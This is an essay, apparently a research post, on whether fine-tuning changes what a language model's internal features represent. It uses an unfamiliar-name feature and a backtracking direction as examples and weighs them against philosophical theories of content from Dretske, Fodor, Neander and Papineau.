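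Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model worked about as well as adding the reasoning model's own vector. In the base model, neither vector produced a single "wait" at any strength up to 20. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Some similarity is expected because both come from the same positions in the same text, so the support for the claim about old representations comes from the effect of the base model's vector on its own.

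These percentages are based on counts of words such as "wait", so a high percentage doesn't show that the model is reasoning carefully. In one steered sample, the model tries to factor 1011 and keeps interrupting itself with the same few remarks. At a steering strength of 8, GPT-4o judged only 48 percent of the sentences picked out by the word count to be backtracking, compared with 63 percent without steering. Ward and colleagues accepted about 83 percent when they checked by hand.

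Because the measure counts particular words, a base model that reconsidered with "actually" or "let me check that" would also score zero. This is possible, since Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already showed the kind of self-reflection associated with reasoning models. Still, Ward and colleagues used the same steering strengths in both models and found a large effect in the reasoning model and none in the base model, which is stronger evidence than the Gemma study offers. If the base model had needed only stronger steering to write "wait", the effect should have appeared somewhere in that range. The test could still have missed a connection that works only when some other feature is active.

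### An effect without a clear trigger

Ward and colleagues couldn't say what the direction represents, but they suggest it is "some more abstract concept" that the two models use differently. When they measured how far the reasoning model's activations pointed along the base model's vector, they found the direction in many contexts. It was sometimes strong when no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They suspect that it is one of several signals that together cause backtracking, partly because steering with it induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

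A direction can have a clear effect without a clear trigger because the two may depend on different parts of it. Suppose the steering vector is $v = (3,1)$ and the part of the model that starts backtracking reads only the second number, with weights $w = (0,1)$. For an activation $h = (h_1, h_2)$, the two measurements are

$$w \cdot v = 1, \qquad v \cdot h = 3h_1 + h_2$$

Steering affects the reader through the second number, but measurements of where the direction is present mostly reflect $h_1$, which could vary with the topic, the sentence structure or anything else that differs on average before backtracking. The second number might be a clean feature with a precise trigger, even though the vector as a whole has no such trigger, or it might not correspond to any such feature. We can't tell which from an average difference between two sets of tokens.

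For this reason, the backtracking direction isn't yet a good example of a feature that kept its trigger. A feature needs a rule for when it is active, and Ward and colleagues don't have one for this direction. They describe their results mainly as proof that the base model has representations related to reasoning, which is fair. The name feature has the opposite weakness. Its trigger is fairly well defined in the base model, but nobody has compared its effect on refusals between versions.

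### A latent that separates names without improving refusals

A replication of the Gemma study gives further reason not to infer a feature's use from its trigger. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, trained an SAE on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model tuned for reasoning. The best latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. Its activation would therefore put a randomly chosen known entity and unknown entity in the right order about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An ordinary classifier trained on the next layer's activations scored 0.887, but the sample was too small to distinguish the two scores.

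Steering with this latent alone had no effect on refusal calibration, which is how well a model's refusals match the questions it can't answer. This is consistent with the result in Gemma, because Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals, and a model that declines every question, including one about a famous player, is badly calibrated. The null result shows that a latent can respond to the right names without being a useful control for when the model declines. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had more success, reducing hallucinations by steering on related directions.

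Vicentino then removed the 200 latents most associated with the distinction, about 0.3 percent of the dictionary. The effect was between four and eight standard deviations from what random sets of latents produced, but when Claude checked the answers, it found that the model was inventing more. Wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62 to 77 percent, and correct ones had dropped from 8 percent to none. An effect can therefore be far stronger than random controls and still not be the one the researcher intended. The original 8 percent is also very low for entities the model supposedly knows, so the labels or the marking may be unreliable. Because the experiment involved only the tuned model, it can't show whether tuning changed what the latents do.

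### The same components with different connections

Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not which connections changed. Researchers can look for those by comparing circuits. A circuit is the part of a model's network that accounts for most of its performance on a task. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one component's output to another's input. The basic way to measure an edge's importance is to remove the edge and see how much worse the model gets, a method that *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) takes from earlier work. As with latents, researchers usually estimate this change from gradients.

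In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied such an estimate before, during and after fine-tuning on arithmetic and other simple mathematics. They deliberately chose tasks that the pretrained models did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, full fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18 to 79 percent. They kept the most important 5 percent of edges at each checkpoint and measured the average change between consecutive checkpoints as a share of the original circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

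This is what we would expect if fine-tuning mostly reconnects existing parts. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning strengthened the old circuit and added a few components. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies using tasks that the models could already do. If base models seldom decline questions about unknown people, declining them might be closer to Wang and colleagues' tasks than to the earlier ones.

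But edges would probably change more than nodes whatever fine-tuning did, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If a circuit had 10 components and 40 edges, 20 of the edges could be replaced by others between the same components without removing any component. The search for circuits also selects different edges when its settings change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits for a single task in the small model GPT-2, found under varying search settings. Of the 464 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 7 appeared in more than 80 percent of them, although the model was the same throughout. Wang and colleagues tested how much their circuits changed when they altered the data, but they didn't subtract that variation from the change between checkpoints.

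A component is also much larger than a feature. An attention head can remain in the circuit while carrying different information, and one edge can carry hundreds of features. The finding therefore makes it plausible that later components have started using old features they did not use before, but it does not identify any such feature.

Hu and colleagues come closer, because each latent in their added networks represents something fine-tuning taught the MLPs to compute. Of the latents they traced hesitation to, 4,812 promote words such as "wait" or "hmm", and another 811 are active almost only on the formatting tokens around the prompt. The two groups depend on each other. With the base model's MLPs, the reasoning model hardly ever hesitates. Adding only the formatting latents to this version gave 0.2 occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, adding only the word-promoting latents gave 1.5,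 and adding both gave 8.2. So part of what fine-tuning added makes the other part effective, which could be why a steering vector that works in a reasoning model does nothing in its base model.

Hu and colleagues also traced what activates the word-promoting latents. In one example, the model correctly works out that the answer to a competition problem is 70, then writes "Wait". The word-promoting latents got some input from the formatting latents and very little from any others that fine-tuning had added. The rest came from the words of the text, through the base model's MLPs. Hu and colleagues take this as support for the view that reasoning models backtrack using representations the base model already had. They found no sign that the model was checking the answer, and little influence from the number 70.

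The support is indirect. The graph traces influence through the base model's MLPs without dividing them into features, so it doesn't identify an old feature that the new latents read. It also uses the reasoning model's attention, which fine-tuning had changed. The models are also from the Qwen family, while Ward and colleagues studied Llama. A researcher could connect the two results by computing a backtracking vector from the base Qwen model and checking whether the word-promoting latents' encoder weights point along it. If many do, the vector is read by latents that didn't exist before fine-tuning. The test would be more informative with a feature whose trigger was known.

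### What a clean demonstration would need

To test the name feature, a researcher would first have to hold the model's knowledge constant, because post-training can change which names the model recognises. She could use only names that both versions of the model know or neither knows, judged with the same prompts. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar controlled setting, in which models keep their knowledge of entities but vary in how readily they express it. It would also help to include the half-familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues discarded, because the feature's response to those names could change even if its response to clearly known or unknown names didn't.

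With these names fixed, she would measure the feature in both versions, in plain text and in questions to an assistant. This would give her two separation scores to compare and the feature's normal range in each version. She could then steer and remove the feature in both versions, only at the name and within that range. Latents with directions close to the name feature's would be a stricter control than random ones, since they might produce refusals for the same accidental reasons.

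The base model would need a prompt that makes declining a plausible continuation. Given only a question, it may continue with more questions or an invented biography, however active the feature is. The prompt could include a few examples of an assistant admitting ignorance about some people and answering questions about others. Measuring the probability of a refusal's first words, as well as counting complete refusals, would help detect a weak effect. If strengthening the feature made the prompted base model decline as readily as the chat model, the connection between the feature and refusal would predate fine-tuning.

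If the base model still didn't respond, the last task would be to find the new connection. Blocking the route through the fact-fetching heads would show whether refusals depend on the old effect on attention. Added networks like those of Hu and colleagues could identify new computations that take the feature as input, if someone extended the method to changes in attention. The strongest result would be a connection from the feature to later layers that exists only in the chat model. Removing it would have to stop the model from declining to answer about Wilson Brown while the feature still fired on his name.

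## The argument that triggers fix content

Even a demonstration like that would leave open what the feature represents in the chat model. One answer is that it represents what it always did, because the same names still activate it. The argument for this answer runs as follows:

1. A feature represents what its firing indicates, or what it has the function of responding to.
2. Fine-tuning left the conditions under which the feature fires as they were.
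3. So the feature still has the same content, and only its use is new.

The conclusion is natural, since a smoke alarm connected to a sprinkler still detects smoke, and few people would say that it now detects a need for water. Triggers persist better in some models and layers than in others, but the argument has problems even where they persist perfectly. The inputs that activate a feature don't determine a single content, and what a firing indicates can change while those inputs stay the same.

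### One trigger, several contents

On the simplest version of the first premise, a state represents whatever causes it. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, explains why this leaves no room for error. If someone mistakes a cow for a horse, a cow causes the mental symbol she uses for horses. The symbol would then mean "horse or cow", and she would have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another "or" to the content. On this version, the unfamiliar-name feature's firing on "Michael Joordan" would just show that its content includes misspelled names of famous people.

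A single list of causes also fits more than one description. *Use and usability* gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. As far as correlation goes, such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. The feature in Gemma fits at least three descriptions. It might represent that the model doesn't recognise a name, that a string of tokens was rare in the training text, or that the model has no facts to recall about whatever the string refers to. All three hold of Wilson Brown, but they disagree about other inputs on which the feature might fire:

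| Input | "Unfamiliar name" | "Rare string" | "Nothing to recall here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Brown | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Michael Joordan", if the model can still recall facts about the player | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| A random serial number | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A new song that shares its title with a famous old one | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| Wilson Brown, after the model has learned about him from a few documents | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |

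It would help to check whether most of the recent song titles that failed to activate the latent in Ferrando and colleagues' test also belong to older songs. If they do, the latent is responding to familiar wording and not to whether the model knows anything about the new song.

But trigger data alone can't settle what the feature represents. If it fired on serial numbers, one researcher could conclude that it represents rare strings, and another that it represents unfamiliar names and misfires on serial numbers. They would accept the same data and disagree only about which firings were errors. A theory of content has to give a reason for counting some firings as errors, and the philosophers Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Karen Neander each proposed one.

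### Dretske: the function of indicating

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske holds that a state indicates a condition if, under certain background circumstances he calls channel conditions, the probability of the condition given the state is 1. A state can't indicate something false, so Dretske distinguished indicating from representing. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can fail to perform that function, as a damaged heart can fail to pump. It acquires the function when selection or learning recruits it because it indicates the condition. If training recruited the feature because it indicated unfamiliar names, the feature represents unfamiliar names, and firing on a familiar one is a mistake.

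But it is hard to say what training recruited the feature to indicate. Dretske saw the same difficulty in certain marine bacteria. Magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. In that case the magnets' indication is wrong if their function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, and they indicate the sediment by indicating the field's direction. Similarly, Gemma's lower layers receive only tokens, so if they detect unfamiliar names, they do it by detecting something about strings.

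Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. The name feature might pass this test if further training could make it fire on an obscure player whom the text describes but doesn't name. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so it can only ever have finitely many ways of detecting the condition. A model likewise gains no new ways after its last training step. Dretske later stopped treating the ability to learn new ways as a condition for having content.

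Dretske's theory also takes effects into account. According to the encyclopedia's summary, a state represents a condition if learning or selection recruited it both to indicate that condition and to cause a movement. Training a language model is similar, since it reinforces a response in the lower layers only for its effect on the output. Anyone who uses Dretske to show that the trigger fixes content is therefore also relying on the feature's earlier use. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function doesn't produce representation at all.

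### Fodor: which causes depend on which

Fodor tried to do without functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out his conditions, which he called asymmetric dependence. Applied to Gemma, they imply that the feature represents unfamiliar names if

- it is a law that unfamiliar names activate it,
- anything else that activates it does so only because unfamiliar names do, and not the other way round, and
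- this dependence holds at a given moment, whatever the order in which the connections formed.

In the standard example, a fox in poor light makes someone think of a dog. It does so only because dogs cause that thought. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still cause it. The thought is therefore about dogs, and having it in response to a fox is an error.

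These conditions concern only what activates a state, so they suit the argument from triggers. They might make the firing on "Michael Joordan" an error, if the lower layers process the typo like any other name they can't match. But they seem to give the feature the content "rare string" rather than "unfamiliar name". If rare strings stopped activating the feature, Wilson Brown's name would stop activating it too. But if every obscure person shared a famous person's name, unfamiliar people would no longer activate the feature, and rare strings still would. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for dogs and the images they cast on the retina.

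Fodor replied, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that almost any glimpse or sound can make someone with the right knowledge think of a cow, so there is no definite list of stimuli for the thought to represent instead of cows. This reply is weaker for a language model, which has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. The list of possible input strings is therefore finite, even if it is very long.

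Steering creates a further difficulty, similar to Adams and Aizawa's objection to Fodor that a microelectrode could produce almost any brain event without the thing the event represents. In Gemma, steering activates the feature regardless of the text. The connection between steering and the feature's activation doesn't depend on unfamiliar names, so the second condition fails. Fodor could exclude such interventions, but he would need a reason that doesn't assume what the feature is about.

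Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory also needs a possible situation, close to the actual one, in which only the thing represented can activate the state. Researchers could approximate this situation by fine-tuning copies of Gemma until serial numbers or misspellings no longer activated the feature, and could record which other responses disappeared at the same time. They would still have to decide which changes to the weights count as small, and different choices might give the feature different contents.

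### Neander: the function of responding

Neander's theory starts from what causes a system to respond. On her view, a visual state represents red if the visual system has the function of producing that state in response to red. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that a system has. A frog's visual system, for example, responds to small, dark, moving things, most of which are food in the frog's habitat, but it is not sensitive to whether they are nutritious. So the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving.

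Neander's theory gives the argument from triggers its best support. Later layers may start using the feature to decline questions, but that doesn't make the lower layers sensitive to anything new. On her theory, the new use is therefore not enough to make the feature represent that the model should decline.

Her theory can also determine whether a state represents a nearer or a more distant cause. A visual system responds to an object by responding to the light the object reflects. If selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the object, the resulting visual state represents the object. By the same rule, the feature represents unfamiliar names if training favoured its response to rare strings because that was a means of responding to unfamiliar names.

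To find out why training favoured the feature's response, a researcher has to ask how it improved the model's predictions. It may have kept attention heads from looking up facts about unfamiliar names. Or it may have helped the model predict that an odd string would reappear later in the document, in which case "rare string" would be the better description. Under Neander's theory, evidence from the lower layers alone can therefore rule out some contents, but choosing among the rest requires evidence about how later layers used the feature during training.

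### The same trigger in different text

The argument also assumes that a feature with the same firing conditions goes on indicating the same thing. An example with invented numbers shows why it might not. The feature fires on 90 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones, in both the base and the chat model. If $F$ means that the feature fires, $U$ that the name is unknown and $K$ that it is known, then the probability that a name is unknown, given a firing, is

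$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(F \mid U)\,P(U) + P(F \mid K)\,P(K)}$$

If 10 percent of the names in a text are unknown, 1,000 names include 100 unknown ones, which produce 90 firings, and 900 known ones, which produce 45. The probability that a name is unknown when the feature fires is then 90/135, or 67 percent. If half the names are unknown, 1,000 names produce 450 firings on unknown names and 25 on known ones, so the probability is 450/475, or 95 percent. The feature follows the same rule in both texts, but its firing indicates an unknown name much more reliably in the second.

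Dretske's doorbell example has the same structure. As long as only people press the doorbells in his neighbourhood, a ring indicates a visitor. If people begin making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels will ring them, and a ring will no longer indicate a visitor because what presses the bell has changed.

Dretske's strict standard requires a probability of 1, so neither 67 nor 95 percent is enough for the firing to indicate an unknown name in either text. The firing does indicate, with probability 1, that the input is one of those that activate the feature. That content survives fine-tuning if the trigger does, but with that content no firing could be false. Channel conditions might restore a more useful content by excluding the known names that activate the feature. But according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone can specify such conditions without circularity, and "cases where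 the feature doesn't misfire" would be circular.

Anyone using the probabilities has to say which text they come from. If they come from pretraining text, the standard for the chat model is set by documents very different from the conversations it now processes. If they come from conversations, a feature's content depends on who uses the model. Two copies of Gemma with identical weights, one answering questions on a sports site and the other on a genealogy site, could then differ in what their features represent.

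### Replies to the base-rate problem

An informational theorist could lower the standard. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that some theorists require only that a state raise the probability of what it carries information about. In the example, a firing raises the probability of an unknown name from 10 to 67 percent in one text and from 50 to 95 in the other. The odds go up by the same factor each time:

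$$\frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(F \mid K)} = \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18$$

On this lower standard, the feature carries information about unknown names in both texts, and its evidence for them is equally strong in each. But a firing also raises the probability of a rare string, a typo or an obscure subject, so the standard gives a stable answer by allowing the feature many contents at once.

Another reply, like Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, compares how reliably different things activate the feature and ignores how common they are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, one kind of thing triggers a mental symbol on four of six encounters and another on three of three. Under the theory, the symbol refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more times. The corresponding rates for the name feature, 90 and 5 percent, do not depend on the mix of names.

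Rupert restricts his theory to natural kinds, such as dogs, and unfamiliar names aren't a natural kind. Lifting the restriction would make the content too narrow. The names that have activated the feature on every occasion so far would score 100 percent, so they would count as its content instead of unfamiliar names in general. Choosing the condition that a firing makes most probable would make the content too broad, because a broader condition is always at least as probable as a narrower one it includes. The content would then be "a name or some other string" rather than "an unfamiliar name".

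Dretske had earlier proposed using history to fix the circumstances. On his view, a state represents what it indicated by the end of a learning period, so later firings can be mistaken. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends. This is less of a problem for a model, because its training stops at a known step, but if training resumes, it is unclear which stage sets the standard. Fodor also objected that the training fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog", because the learner would have taken a fox for a dog if one had appeared on the last day. This objection applies more directly to models. The feature would probably have fired on "Michael Joordan" if it had appeared in the last batch of pretraining text, so the learning period doesn't by itself exclude typos from what the feature represents.

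Neander's theory offers the best reply, because it doesn't require a firing to make anything probable. If the lower layers have the function of responding to unfamiliar names, they still have it when users start asking about more famous people. Ruth Millikan's objection to Dretske supports this reply. She pointed out that one person's visual system can't have the function of maintaining a correlation across everyone's visual systems. Gemma's lower layers similarly can't control which names people type, so it would be strange if they had the function of making 95 percent of firings correct, though they can have the function of responding in a certain way to each name. Neander's theory preserves the inference from a constant trigger to constant content, but it relies on the lower layers' function, which couldn't be identified without evidence about later layers.

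### When the content is about the model

If the feature represents "I have no facts about this", its content is about the model itself, so training can change whether it is true. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as "unfamiliar", from propositions, such as "I have no facts about Wilson Brown", which can be true or false. Finding active concepts doesn't show which proposition they form, since "kill" and "humans" could belong to "kill humans" or to "don't kill humans". This caution also applies to the feature, but its firing can still be correct or mistaken if it applies a concept to the name at its position.

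Suppose that developers fine-tune Gemma on a few documents about Wilson Brown's invented career. The model learns where he was born, but the feature still fires on his name as before. If the feature's content is "I have no facts about this", firings that used to be true are now false, even though the trigger is the same and fine-tuning need not have changed how later layers use the feature.

This doesn't refute the argument's conclusion. "The shop is shut" means the same thing after the shop opens, and the feature's content could likewise have stayed the same while becoming false of Wilson Brown. But that description isn't available if a feature's content is whatever its firings currently indicate. If fine-tuning taught the model about most of the names that activate the feature, a firing would no longer be evidence that facts were missing. The feature's content would then have to change,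 perhaps to "rare string", even though its trigger and use had both stayed the same. If content depends on function instead, the feature can keep its old content and the firings can count as errors.

The word "I" also complicates the claim that the content is the same in both models, because in each model it refers to that model. When two people say "I'm hungry", the sentence has the same meaning, but each person is making a claim about themselves. The base and chat versions of Gemma might represent the same thing only in this looser sense.

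Buras argued that some thoughts are about themselves and that nothing causes itself, so these thoughts can't get their content from their causes. The name feature would be about the model's memory, not its own firing, so the objection doesn't apply directly. But Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the feature makes the heads that fetch facts attend less to the name. If the feature's content is "no facts will be retrieved for this name", a firing on "Michael Joordan" could help make itself true. Neander's theory can't assign that content, because the failure to retrieve facts comes after the firing and so can't cause it. Dretske's definition of indication doesn't rule it out, because it doesn't require the indicated condition to cause the firing.

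Another useful experiment would be to train one copy of Gemma on documents that give facts about Wilson Brown, and another on documents that mention his name equally often without saying anything about him. If the feature stopped firing only in the copy trained on the facts, "nothing to recall here" would be the better description. If it stopped in both, familiarity with the name would be enough to turn it off. If it kept firing in both, that would favour "rare string", provided there were few enough documents that the name was still rare. The experimenters would need to check the model's answers to see what it had learned, but they wouldn't need to measure what later layers do with the feature.

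### What a stable trigger supports

Whether "rare string" and "nothing to recall here" describe the same names depends on the inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 names in edited text include 100 that the model knows nothing about and 2 misspellings of famous names that it could still answer questions about. The model then has nothing to recall for 98 percent of the 102 rare strings. If 1,000 names in conversations include the same 100 unknown names but 50 such misspellings, the figure is 67 percent. A researcher who compared the two models only on edited text could reasonably treat the two descriptions as the same content. In conversations she would have to choose between them, and her choice would determine whether the chat model's refusals were mistaken.

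A stable trigger therefore supports stable content only within a fixed domain, and only if we have some way to choose among the possible contents that fit the same cases there. For Gemma, the domain might be correctly spelled names of players, films, cities and songs. If the trigger persisted on those names, and the model's knowledge and the mix of names stayed the same, a firing would carry the same information about them in both versions. That is a good reason not to conclude from the chat model's refusals alone that the feature now represents "I should decline". It leaves open whether the feature originally represented unfamiliar names, rare strings or missing facts. Theories that appeal to a function could help us decide, but to apply them we would need to know what the feature did for the rest of the model.

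## The argument that uses fix content

Some philosophers hold that a representation's content depends mainly on its consumers, and much less on what triggers it. Applied to fine-tuning, their view suggests an argument for the opposite conclusion:

1. What a feature represents depends on what its consumers do with it.
2. Fine-tuning changed what the consumers do with the unfamiliar-name feature.
3. So fine-tuning changed what the feature represents.

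Even if the second premise is true of Gemma, which nobody has yet shown, the argument depends on an ambiguity in "what its consumers do". The phrase can mean every effect the feature has on later layers, or the job those effects do, which fixes the conditions under which they succeed. Steering and removal measure the effects. Two quite different effects can succeed under the same condition, so a change in the effects need not be a change in the job.

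### When a response succeeds

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that a belief could be identified by the circumstances in which acting on it is useful. If a chicken refuses to eat a certain caterpillar, and refusing is useful only if the caterpillar is poisonous, then the chicken believes that the caterpillar is poisonous. Philosophers call this approach success semantics.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a biological version, using Millikan's distinction between the producer of a representation and its consumer. The consumer responds to the representation with some behaviour $B$, whose purpose is to achieve some end $E$. The representation's content is the condition $C$ that ensures that $B$ achieves $E$. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls, and looking up protects them from eagles. The call therefore means "eagle", even if the callers also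 give it for clouds and low-flying aeroplanes. Millikan, unlike Neander, similarly concludes that the frog's visual state represents food, because snapping benefits the frog only if the target is food.

In Gemma, the lower layers produce the feature and later layers consume it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend studying such consumers, because similar activations in two models do not show what either model represents. If the base version uses the feature to suppress recall, as the attention experiments suggest, Papineau's scheme applies to the two versions as follows:

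| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Attention heads look up fewer facts about the name | The model declines to answer |
| Purpose | Predict the next token accurately | Avoid giving the user invented facts |
| When the response serves its purpose | The model has no facts about the name | The model has no facts about the name |

Both responses are right for Wilson Brown but wrong for "Michael Joordan" if the model could have recalled the player's birthplace. The use has changed, but the condition for success is the same, so on this theory the feature's content is the same. Adding a search tool might change the use again without changing the content, because looking up a name is most useful when the model's memory holds nothing about it.

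One might object that post-training makes a model more cautious, so the feature comes to mean "I might be wrong about this name". Suppose developers score a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −4. If the model would get six of ten half-familiar names right and four wrong, answering all ten scores $6 - 16 = -10$ and declining all ten scores 0. Training would favour declining all ten, even though the model would have answered six correctly.

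Papineau's treatment of false alarms suggests that this caution doesn't change the content. He imagines monkeys so wary that clouds and aeroplanes prompt the vast majority of their eagle calls. The call still means "eagle", because looking up benefits the monkeys only when there is an eagle. Likewise, all the benefit of declining in the example comes from the four names the model would have got wrong. A heavier penalty for wrong answers can therefore lead training to tolerate more mistaken firings without changing what they represent.

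### A use that changes the content

The same theory gives a different result if developers reward refusals for another reason. Suppose they want the model to withhold information about private people, and reward it for saying that it doesn't discuss them. Since models know little about most private people, training might connect the unfamiliar-name feature to this refusal. The refusal serves its purpose only if the person is private, so the feature would now represent that the name belongs to a private person.

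| Case | "No facts about this name" | "Private person" |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on a private person the model knows nothing about | Correct | Correct |
| Fires on an obscure professional player | Correct | Mistaken |
| Fires on "Michael Joordan" | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Stays inactive on a private person whose address the model has memorised | Correct | Mistaken |

The feature's trigger is the same throughout. Steering might also produce refusals whichever reason the developers had, so the researcher couldn't tell which content the feature has by counting refusals. They would need to know what post-training rewarded, or at least compare the refusals on cases that fit one content but not the other.

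The feature may also keep its old consumers. After the privacy training, the attention heads might still look up fewer facts when it fires, which would be the right response when the model had no facts to look up. A theorist could then say that the feature has one content for the heads and another for the refusal, or that it has a single content, the condition under which both responses succeed. On the second view, firing on an obscure professional player would be an error even when the heads were right to look up fewer facts.

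What the feature represents also depends on how many steps lie between it and the refusal. In Papineau's example, other parts of the visual system use the outputs of edge detectors to build representations of whole objects. The detectors represent edges, because the next stage uses their outputs as signs of edges. By the same reasoning, if the name feature affects refusals only through a later feature, such as Minder and colleagues' missing-information latent, the name feature still represents only something about names.

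### Content as the whole role

The argument is stronger if use means everything the feature does. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended functional-role semantics, the theory that a state's content depends on its role in the whole system: what causes it, which other states it leads to and how it affects behaviour. The theory is most convincing for logical words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) allow that a model that learned how "and" relates to other expressions might thereby have learned the word's full meaning.

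If a feature's whole role determines its content, a new connection between the name feature and declining is enough to change the name feature's content. But this view implies too many changes in content. Full fine-tuning adjusts most of a model's weights, so nearly every feature's role changes at least slightly. Training a model to be polite would therefore change the content of its feature for DNA sequences. Every step of pretraining would also have changed the content of most features, so no feature could keep its content long enough for anyone to say that the model had learned it.

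Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this kind of objection in *Holism* (1992). If all of a belief's connections contribute to its content, two people who differ in any related belief cannot share it, and nobody can keep a belief while learning something relevant to it. On this view, the chat model never uses an old concept in a new way, because a new use always makes a new concept.

One reply is that only a core of the role determines content. Applying this to a model's weights requires some way to choose the core. Suppose that the name feature has these effects on three later parts of the model:

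| | Looking up facts | Predicting that the name will recur | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chat model | −4 | 2 | 3 |

If the core is only the strongest effect, the content stays the same, because that effect is on looking up facts in both models. If the core is the two strongest effects, the content changes, because declining replaces prediction. The weights do not indicate how many effects to include. Circuit researchers also use cutoffs, but they choose them to make the circuits manageable. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept the most important 5 percent of edges. Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone could draw this boundary in a principled way for human concepts either.

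Another reply gives up identity of content and settles for similarity. Treating the two rows as vectors, their cosine is

$$\frac{(-4)(-4) + 2 \times 2 + 0 \times 3}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{29}} \approx 0.83$$

This suggests that most of the content survived, but the cosine depends on how the researcher divides up the model. If two attention heads each receive an effect of −4 and she counts them separately, the cosine rises to 0.89, although neither model has changed.

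Fodor and Lepore objected that similarity requires shared respects in which to compare two roles, and that people with different beliefs may not share any. The objection is weaker for a base model and its chat version, because every component of one has a counterpart in the other. But if fine-tuning changed the information an attention head carries, a feature that affects that head the same way in both models would not have the same role in both.

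A more principled core would contain only the connections that help explain why the system succeeds at its task. That would exclude incidental effects on unlikely tokens. It would also bring functional-role semantics close to Papineau's theory, on which a new connection doesn't always change the content.

### Room for error

Robert Cummins argued in the 1990s that theories that base content on use leave too little room for error. Someone who follows a map of Paris in Rome goes wrong because the map shows Paris however she uses it. If using it in Rome made it a map of Rome, she couldn't misuse it. Similarly, if the chat model's refusals help determine what the name feature represents, it is hard to see how declining to answer about "Michael Joordan" could be a misuse of the feature.

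The objection is strong against theories on which a feature's whole role fixes its content. The role includes declining on that misspelling, and also any failure to decline when the feature fires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if functions are a subset of what an item is disposed to do, the item cannot have a function it is unable to perform. Many functionalists avoid this by appealing to a state's normal role. They then have to say what makes a role normal, and if the normal role is what usually happens, it depends on which names users type.

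Papineau's theory leaves more room for error, because a response can occur without the condition that would make it succeed. It also separates errors in the feature from errors in its consumers. For example, the chat model invented a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst. If the feature fired on his name, it fired correctly and the later layers failed to respond as they should. If it didn't fire, the error was in the lower layers.

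A good outcome doesn't prove that the firing was correct either. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief about the stream was false. Suppose the name feature misfires on LeBron James when a user asks what James dreamed about last night. Declining is the right response because the question is unanswerable, but the misfire leads to it only by luck, since the model has plenty of facts about James.

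Cummins and colleagues later argued that a representation can have content that the system can't yet exploit. Zhou's experiment with OpenMath2 seems to be an example, since the base model's early state already contained what the new late layers needed. Defenders of consumer theories can reply that the state contained information, which became content only when something used it. This reply is consistent, but it means that content doesn't help explain why the new layers could use the old state so easily.

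### Which training supplies the function

Most consumer theorists appeal to selected effects to explain what a response is supposed to achieve. On this account, the function of hearts is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, which explains why hearts still exist. Goldstein and Levinstein extend the idea to language models by describing training as artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss.

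A chat model, however, has been through at least two kinds of training. Pretraining may have favoured the name feature because it improved predictions, and post-training because it led to refusals. Similarly, selection favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. To account for such cases, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith each proposed a modern-history version of the theory, in which only recent selection determines a trait's function.

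On the modern-history view, post-training determines which functions the chat model's features have. If post-training no longer favoured suppressing recall, the feature might still make the attention heads look up fewer facts, but that effect would be vestigial, like an emu's wings, and no longer one of its functions. If the whole training history counted, the feature would have both its old function and its new one.

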